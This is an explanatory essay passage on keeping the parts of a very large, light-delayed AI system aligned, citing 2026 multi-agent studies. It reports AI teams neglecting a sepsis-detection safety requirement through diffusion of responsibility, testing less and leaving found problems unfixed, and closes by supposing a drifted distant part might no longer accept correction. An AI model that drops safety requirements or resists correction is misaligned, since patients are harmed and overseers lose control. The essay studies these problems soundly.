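The table shows how far away the coordinator can be if signals travel at the speed of light and the decision itself takes no time:

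| Deadline | Greatest distance to the coordinator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | |
| 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | slightly more than the Earth's diameter |
| 1 second | 150,000 km | less than halfway to the Moon |
| 1 minute | 9 million km | 23 times the distance to the Moon |
| 1 hour | 3.6 AU | |
| 1 day | 87 AU | twice the distance from the Sun to Pluto |
| 1 year | half a light-year | |

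The rule applies to each decision separately. A machine orbiting 50 AU from its coordinator has to avoid collisions by itself, but it can wait for instructions about next year's work.

As in a coherent Dyson Mind, the coordinator can send goals and rules in advance, but the part still has to judge which rule fits the situation.

### Whether shared parameters and goals keep parts aligned

A part that acts alone can still do what the rest of the system would want. One way to arrange this is to make every part a copy of the same AI model, with the same parameters and the same written goals. Error correction can preserve the parameters and goals exactly for as long as the hardware lasts. Each copy can also predict what another will do by considering what it would do itself in the same position.

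But copies that think alike can get in each other's way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a routing experiment in which AI agents and people received a shared forecast about other drivers. The agents tended to react alike and crowded onto the same road. More than half of the 240 people averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did.

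*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests a remedy. Groups of nine agents chose between two services, and a group completed all eight jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. The researchers gave all the agents in some groups the same random number and each agent in the other groups a different one. In two of the models, agents chose each service at almost the same overall rate in both cases, but the groups with different numbers split between the services much more successfully. Designers of a system with distant parts could therefore give the parts different numbers or roles before they separate, so that they can later divide some kinds of work without contact.

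Roles also create problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine running the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping costs low, and the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

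The teams gave more weight to cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of its copies would behave.

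Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the problems they found. Accounting for these differences reduced the average gap across the models from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, with a safety lead with authority to change any part of the program. Only the document would work equally well over long distances, because it can be sent in advance. By itself, though, it helped modestly and inconsistently. A safety lead would learn of a distant site's work after a delay, and any correction would take time to arrive. Each site could have its own lead, but someone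 would still have to check how the work of different sites fitted together.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people and so begin with different goals. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent with messaging and 7 per cent without it. Agents in larger teams were also less likely to act. With Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

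Instructions given in advance sometimes made up for the disadvantage of dividing work among several agents. In a simulated clinic, each caller's agent had to find an urgent appointment in a full calendar and rebook the patient it displaced. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases, and a single agent in 84.3 per cent. When the researchers told the team's agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams succeeded in 95.3 per cent. This is encouraging for systems whose parts can rarely communicate, but the researchers gave these instructions after seeing how the teams failed. The designers of a very large system would have to anticipate its failures or wait for reports from distant parts before correcting them.

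The agents in both studies differed in role, information or goals, but neither study tested light delay. Srinivasan and colleagues also used only Claude models. Still, the results show that dividing a task among agents can change what they do, even when every agent has the same parameters. Distance forces a similar division and makes it slower to correct.

Parts that are separated for a long time may also come to interpret the same goals differently, because they learn from different experiences. Fixing their parameters would prevent some of this change, but it would make them less able to adapt, and their stored memories would still diverge. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that agents can work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to treat each other as distinct, long-lived peers. Correcting a part whose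 goals had changed would take at least 13 years across the parsec-sized swarm, and by then the part might no longer accept correction.
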